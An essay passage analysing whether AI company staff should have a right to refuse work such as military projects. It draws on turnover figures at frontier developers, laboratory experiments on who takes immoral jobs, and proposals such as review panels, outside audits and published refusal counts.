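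Supporters of military AI worry about national defence. Aiken and colleagues quote Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, as saying that the country is in trouble if big technology companies turn their backs on the Pentagon. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) points out that commercial companies lead AI development and that the US military lags far behind them in adopting it. If refusals delay a system that is better at telling soldiers from civilians, people may die as a result. A country that lets its engineers refuse could also lose ground to one that doesn't.

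A right to refuse is unlikely to stop many defence projects or weaken national defence much, because a large company should usually find enough willing staff. Fewer than a quarter of Aiken's respondents felt negative about Pentagon projects. Bowne also concluded that AI companies see the Pentagon as an attractive customer, and that its contracting rules are among the biggest obstacles to working with it.

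The last objection is that people's consciences may not respond most strongly to the biggest dangers. The researchers whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed in 2019 gave high priority to preventing bias in criminal justice, making self-driving cars safe and preventing mass surveillance. They gave significantly less weight than the American public did to making AI systems share human values. An engineer can easily picture the victims of a missile, but a training run that might produce an uncontrollable model looks much like ordinary work, and few people feel revulsion at it.

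This objection was stronger in 2019 than it is now. More than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and the fears Mills reports are about loss of control. But employees risk less by signing than by refusing work, and researchers who fear losing a race to a rival may go on training models they consider dangerous.

### How long companies will need their staff

All these estimates assume that companies need people to do the work. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). If everyone at DeepMind stopped work, most of its development would stop too.

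But that figure doesn't show how many people each change needs. One engineer directing a group of AI agents may be able to do what several engineers did before. Suppose 12 people can still do the job and each independently refuses with probability 40%. If the job needs eight of them, refusals block it 56% of the time. If AI reduces the number needed to six, refusals block it 16% of the time, and if it needs only four, 1.5%. Once a single person can do the job with AI's help, one willing person is enough, as in the mouse experiment.

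Lovely argued in May 2026 that AI researchers are working to make themselves replaceable and should use their influence while they have it. People were increasingly saying at the time that AI might fully automate AI research within the year, though Lovely expected it to take longer. AI agents can also refuse tasks, but the company that trains them largely decides which tasks they refuse.

Automation could make a few people more important for a while if they are the only ones who understand how the systems work. An evaluator's power to withhold approval could last longer, because it comes from a rule rather than from her technical skill. Even if AI can run every safety test, a company needs her approval to release a model as long as its safety framework or the law requires a qualified person to give it. Companies will be tempted to drop that requirement once they no longer need her for testing,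 so the requirement would be more secure in a statute than in a framework that the company can amend.

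## Checking who is hired, who stays and who leaves

An evaluator's power to withhold approval makes AI safer only if the company still employs evaluators who would use it. A right to refuse can affect whether it does, by changing who joins, stays and leaves (selection effects). The right may attract applicants who would otherwise avoid a company with military customers, and keep employees who would otherwise resign. But it also moves objectors off sensitive projects, which leaves those projects to the people with the fewest doubts about them.

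### A company of 100

Suppose a company has 100 employees, 20 of whom have strong scruples about its military work. Five of the 20 belong to the 25-person team that adapts its model for the military. Without a right to refuse, ten of the 20 resign, and only one of their ten replacements shares their scruples, so the company has 11 employees with scruples. With the right, only two resign, so the company still has about 18. But all five on the military team have transferred, so nobody left on that team has strong scruples about the work.

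On these numbers, a right to refuse keeps careful people in the company but takes them off the work where they are most needed. The harm to the project depends on what the five would have done without the right.

| | People with scruples in the company | On the military project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 20 | 5 |
| No right; ten resign, spread evenly across teams | 11 | About 3 |
| No right; ten resign, including all five on the project | 11 | 0 or 1 |
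| No right; one resigns, from another team | 19 | 5 |
| With a right | 18 | 0 |

The people doing the military work have the strongest reason to resign. If all five are among the ten who would resign without the right to object, the project loses its careful staff either way, but the company keeps seven more careful people in other roles if the right exists. The right does the most harm if hardly anyone would have resigned without it, because the project then loses five people who would have stayed and the company retains nobody extra.

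### How many people resign

Very few of the Google staff who protested against Project Maven left, so it resembles the case in which hardly anyone resigns. People seem more willing to leave when their employer pays them to. In 2020 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it would engage only minimally with politics, and offered four to six months' severance to employees who disagreed. *Coinbase says 60 employees are leaving over its apolitical stance* (Shen, 2020) reports that about 60 people, or 5% of staff, accepted. Around 8% had expressed interest, according to a source cited in Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase to Lose Dozens of Staffers Over Ban on Politicking* (2020).

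Basecamp, a small software company, lost a much larger share of its staff after it banned political discussion at work in 2021. Huet (2021), in *Basecamp’s ban on political talk prompts wave of employees to quit*, reported that more than a dozen people announced their resignations four days later. Within hours of a staff meeting that left several people in tears, at least 20 of the 57 employees said they would take buyouts, according to Platformer's *How Basecamp blew up*. ITPro's *Basecamp loses a third of its staff* reported that those leaving included the heads of design, marketing and customer support.

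Both companies were restricting what staff could say, which is almost the reverse of granting a right to refuse. Nobody measured whether the people who left had stronger scruples than those who stayed, and some may have left for the money. Still, between 5% and 35% of staff left within days or weeks, and the ten resignations in the example fall inside that range. A paid-exit clause like the French journalists' could lead to similar departures at an AI company. It would be fair to the people who leave, but the company could quickly lose many of its most careful staff.

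### Departures from frontier developers

The best figures on AI companies cover all technical staff or all employees. The venture capital firm SignalFire counted how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same company two years later. The share was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Fortune (2025) reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way.

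*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes a newer analysis by the firm Zeki Data, which used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

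These ratios mostly measure growth. A company that grows from 100 researchers to 200 while losing 20 has a ratio of 6. If it grows to only 110 and also loses 20, its ratio is 1.5. The ratios also don't show why people left. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan about rivals' pay offers, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public.

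No frontier developer is known to publish how many of its safety staff leave, so the evidence comes from press reports, mostly about individuals and teams at OpenAI. A former researcher quoted by Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, said that nearly half of the company's staff who had worked on the safety of future, more general AI had left by August 2024. In February 2026, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within about a week of each other (Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*).

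OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left in July as the company merged safety with research (Stan, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, 2026). By mid-August three more senior people had left, including the head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year (Axios, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team, quit soon afterwards and argued that AI companies should be run like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

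Such reports can't show whether safety staff leave faster than their colleagues unless we also know how many people worked on safety. A third of the OpenAI hires in SignalFire's sample had left within two years, so some of these departures would have happened anyway. But losing four senior people responsible for safety and ethics in one summer looks like more than ordinary turnover.

A safety team can also disappear without anyone leaving the company. Early in 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team and moved the seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but the company says that team still exists (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*).

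A right to refuse would probably not have kept many of those who left on principle. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, in the Chinese column 不懂经 (2026), summarises New York Magazine's interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Some feared losing control of the technology, some opposed military work, and some thought they could study its effects on society better from outside. According to the column, they knew about the dangers when they joined but later lost trust in the companies and their leaders. Turner and Liguori had also lost faith in their employer. Being excused from one task doesn't restore that trust, so the example's figure of two resignations among the 20 is probably too low.

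Keeping people also has a downside, because a public resignation can warn outsiders. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon's announcement that he was leaving Anthropic led to a surge of public attention to AI risk, which grew when chief executives called for a slowdown. If he had quietly moved to another team, few people outside the company would have heard. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so a count of departing safety staff would not have included him.

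### Who takes work that looks immoral

The example also assumes that all five people with scruples would leave the military project if they could. Schneider, Brun and Weber tested something similar in two laboratory job markets in Zurich (*Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, 2024).

The researchers first measured scruples with a game. Each participant privately saw a die roll and reported a number to another person. A higher number earned the participant more, but a false report could cost the other person money and reduce a charitable donation. In the first experiment, 66 of the 240 participants lied for their own gain. The researchers classed the other 174 as having stronger moral concerns.

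The participants then spent 15 rounds competing for work. In some markets the job was harmless, while in others it was to recommend the worst of ten options to a client and claim that this option would save the most children from malaria. Participants with strong scruples asked for the dishonest work in 61.6% of rounds, compared with 90.6% for the rest, but the two groups behaved alike when the work was harmless. With fewer people willing to do it, the dishonest job paid about 2.6 Swiss francs more per round than the harmless one, which paid roughly 3.

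A person who turned down the dishonest job might have been trying to prevent harm, because some jobs then stayed empty. The second experiment, with 354 participants, removed that reason by having computer-controlled workers fill any job that people refused. The harmful job was to spread a false claim about gun deaths among children and move donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association, which lobbies against gun controls. A person who took the job could give up 0.20 francs of pay to cut the amount moved from 0.60 francs to 0.40. Someone who cared only about the result therefore had a reason to take it. A utilitarian would advise George the chemist to take his job for the same reason.

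The people with scruples still tended to avoid the harmful job. They did it in about 44% of rounds, compared with 65% for the others. Those who didn't get the job did neutral work at a fixed wage, much as an objector at a company would move to another project.

Even so, people with scruples did the harmful job only about a quarter less often than similar people did a beneficial version of it. If AI staff behaved the same way, three or four of the five might stay on the military project. This is a rough guide at best, because the stakes were less than a franc and the participants were mostly students with no career to protect.

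Schneider and colleagues also found higher pay in real industries that people consider immoral. They asked Swiss students and a broader sample of residents to rate how immoral industries were, then compared the ratings with the wages of tens of thousands of employees from 2010 to 2016. Industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 7.4% to 14.8% more, depending on the industries and raters, after allowing for differences such as experience and company location. Weapons manufacturing, tobacco wholesaling and lending stood out, but they may pay well for other reasons, so the experiments are better evidence that moral objections themselves raise wages.

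A company that lets its staff refuse military work may have to pay more to get that work done, and the extra money will go disproportionately to the people who mind the work least.

### Whether careful people act on their scruples

Removing people with scruples from a project matters only if they would have behaved differently from others there. In the second experiment they did, giving up pay to improve the result in 40% of cases across the harmful and beneficial jobs, compared with 16% for everyone else.

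In the team of 25, these rates mean that about five members would make such a sacrifice on a given occasion while the careful people are there (5 × 0.40 + 20 × 0.16 = 5.2). If all five leave and people without scruples replace them, four would (25 × 0.16). The team becomes about a quarter less careful, which is a real loss but a much smaller one than saying the project has "none" left suggests.

Reassuringly, people who accept objectionable work don't necessarily stop caring about its effects. Workers gave up pay to do good about 34% of the time in the harmful job and 17% in the beneficial one, though the researchers had predicted the opposite. Higher wages in the harmful job seem to explain part of the gap, and some workers may have been making up for taking that job.

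But giving up 0.20 francs in private is much easier than telling a manager that a launch should wait. There is less evidence from inside AI companies, and it concerns elite researchers. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped persuade the company to work with lawmakers, and it later backed a California bill requiring independent audits. OpenAI says its policies depend mainly on what it sees in its own technology.

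If the employees are right, people with scruples can influence a company without working on the project that troubles them. Keeping 18 of them instead of 11 could then do some good even if none of them works on the military team. But they need to feel safe speaking up. Researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said the firings would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

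### Whether the right would attract careful applicants

For most applicants, a right to refuse is unlikely to outweigh pay. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Respondents ranked six considerations, placing pay first, with an average rank of 2.3, and ethical concerns last, at 5.0. About 65% had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

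The survey then told respondents when their applications conflicted with their stated concerns. Only 55% of those told said they were now less likely to apply to the company in question. Others said that somebody else would do the job anyway, or that every large company did something objectionable. One wrote that they would take an internship "from Satan" to avoid homelessness.

The sample is too small to represent all students, and people who answer unpaid surveys may be unusually engaged. But the results suggest whom a right to object might attract. Among those in their final year or just graduated, 30% were concerned about military use of their work. Several people with this concern said it depended on what their own team did. A right to refuse particular projects is designed for people like them. No known study has tested whether advertising such a right attracts more of them, although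 Schneider and colleagues cite a field experiment in which a firm that advertised its work as socially useful got substantially more applicants.

At a fast-growing company, who applies can matter more than who resigns. OpenAI's research and engineering staff has roughly doubled each year since 2022, according to Nolan. Suppose the company in the example doubles by hiring another 100 people. If one in ten of the new hires has strong scruples, the company ends up with 28 such people out of 200 if it has a right to object, and 21 if it doesn't. If the right raises the share among new hires to one in five, the company ends up with 38.

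A careful engineer who joins a company because she can refuse military projects will probably spend her time improving the general model, which the military also uses. The right to refuse could therefore help the company recruit talented people whose work makes its military products better.

### Whether employers would screen them out

A company that finds objectors expensive could grant the right and then avoid hiring anyone likely to use it. If screening cut the share of new hires with strong scruples from one in 10 to one in 20, the 200-person company would have 23 such employees, barely more than the 21 it would have had without the right.

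Abdalla and colleagues think companies are unlikely to identify such applicants, who probably won't say what they think. A student who helped with the study asked to remain anonymous for fear of harming their career. But recruiters can search for an applicant's name on an open letter, or ask in an interview how she feels about government customers. Schneider and colleagues also developed a questionnaire on moral concerns, whose results correlated with how people behaved in the dice game and the job market. The questionnaire would work less well in hiring, because applicants would soon learn which answers got them the job.

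A regulator could test for screening by sending out matched applications that differ in one line, such as membership of a campaign against autonomous weapons. If 20% of ordinary applications and 12% of those with the extra line led to an interview, the regulator would need about 650 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Sending that many is possible for junior engineering jobs across several companies, but not for senior researchers, whom recruiters know by name.

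An outside body could instead survey applicants confidentially and compare those who received offers with those who didn't. If 30% of equally qualified applicants have strong concerns but only 15% of those with offers do, the company is probably screening them out. If the share falls only between offer and acceptance, applicants with concerns are turning the company down. A company should also promise not to ask about conscience before it makes an offer.

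### Bringing scrutiny back to the project

A company can't force careful people to stay on work they object to without taking away their right to object, but it can have other people check that work. Four methods are worth comparing, although there is little evidence on how any of them would work at an AI company.

**Mixed review panels** let people outside the project examine its test results and ask questions that the team must answer before release. The company could draw five reviewers by lot from all 100 employees, so that nobody has to declare their views. The chance that the panel includes at least one employee with strong scruples is 64% if the company has 18 of them, but 45% if it has only 11. Keeping such employees at the company, even on other work, therefore helps the project indirectly. An objector must be free to decline to serve, and some reviewers would need security clearance.

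**Rotation** moves staff on and off the sensitive team every six months or so. It brings in people who haven't become used to the team's shortcuts and lets more employees learn what the project involves. But objectors would refuse their turn, so the team would still consist of willing people. The team would also keep losing experienced people, which could make a targeting system more dangerous.

**Outside audit** is the only one of the four that doesn't depend on whom the company employs. Former AI company staff have founded independent auditors such as AVERI, which the 不懂经 column mentions. An auditor visits occasionally and may see only what managers show it, so it can miss small decisions that a worried team member would notice. It also needs access to classified work and some independence from the company that pays it.

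**Publishing anonymous counts of refusals** costs almost nothing and could help people who don't speak up because they underestimate how many colleagues share their concerns. In the student survey, 30% were concerned about military use, but respondents thought only 17% of their field was. An engineer who learns that nine colleagues have refused a project knows she isn't alone. The company should combine small projects until each published figure covers at least five refusals, so that readers can't identify anyone. Managers may still discourage refusals to keep the number low.

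For a military or other high-risk project, the best combination would be an outside audit and a panel drawn by lot, because the auditor is independent and the panel knows the company. Published counts are worth adding everywhere. Rotation is the weakest choice because it does the least about the people who are missing.

### Figures to track

| Figure | What it would show |
| --- | --- |
| Refusals per 100 people assigned, by type of project | Which work staff object to; a sudden fall could mean agreement or fear |
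| Share of staff with strong concerns, on sensitive projects and in the whole company, from an anonymous outside survey | Whether reassignment has removed careful people from a project |
| Safety concerns reported per 100 staff, on sensitive and ordinary projects | Whether the people who remain still speak up |
| Resignations among objectors and among other staff over two years | Whether the right keeps objectors or only delays their departure |
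| Resignations, dismissals and transfers of safety staff, counted separately | Whether safety teams are shrinking, even if nobody leaves the company |
| Reasons that leavers give to an outside interviewer | Whether a right to refuse could have kept them |
| Share with strong concerns among applicants, people with offers and new hires | Whether the company screens careful people out or they turn it down |
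| Pay on sensitive projects compared with similar work elsewhere | How hard it is to find willing staff |

One company's figures will often be too small to interpret. With 20 objectors, the difference between a 10% and a 20% resignation rate is two people. A regulator could combine the numbers from all large developers if they used the same definitions. In surveys of small teams, if one person in 25 reports strong concerns, the manager may guess who it is, so the outside body should give the company only a range, such as "under 10%".
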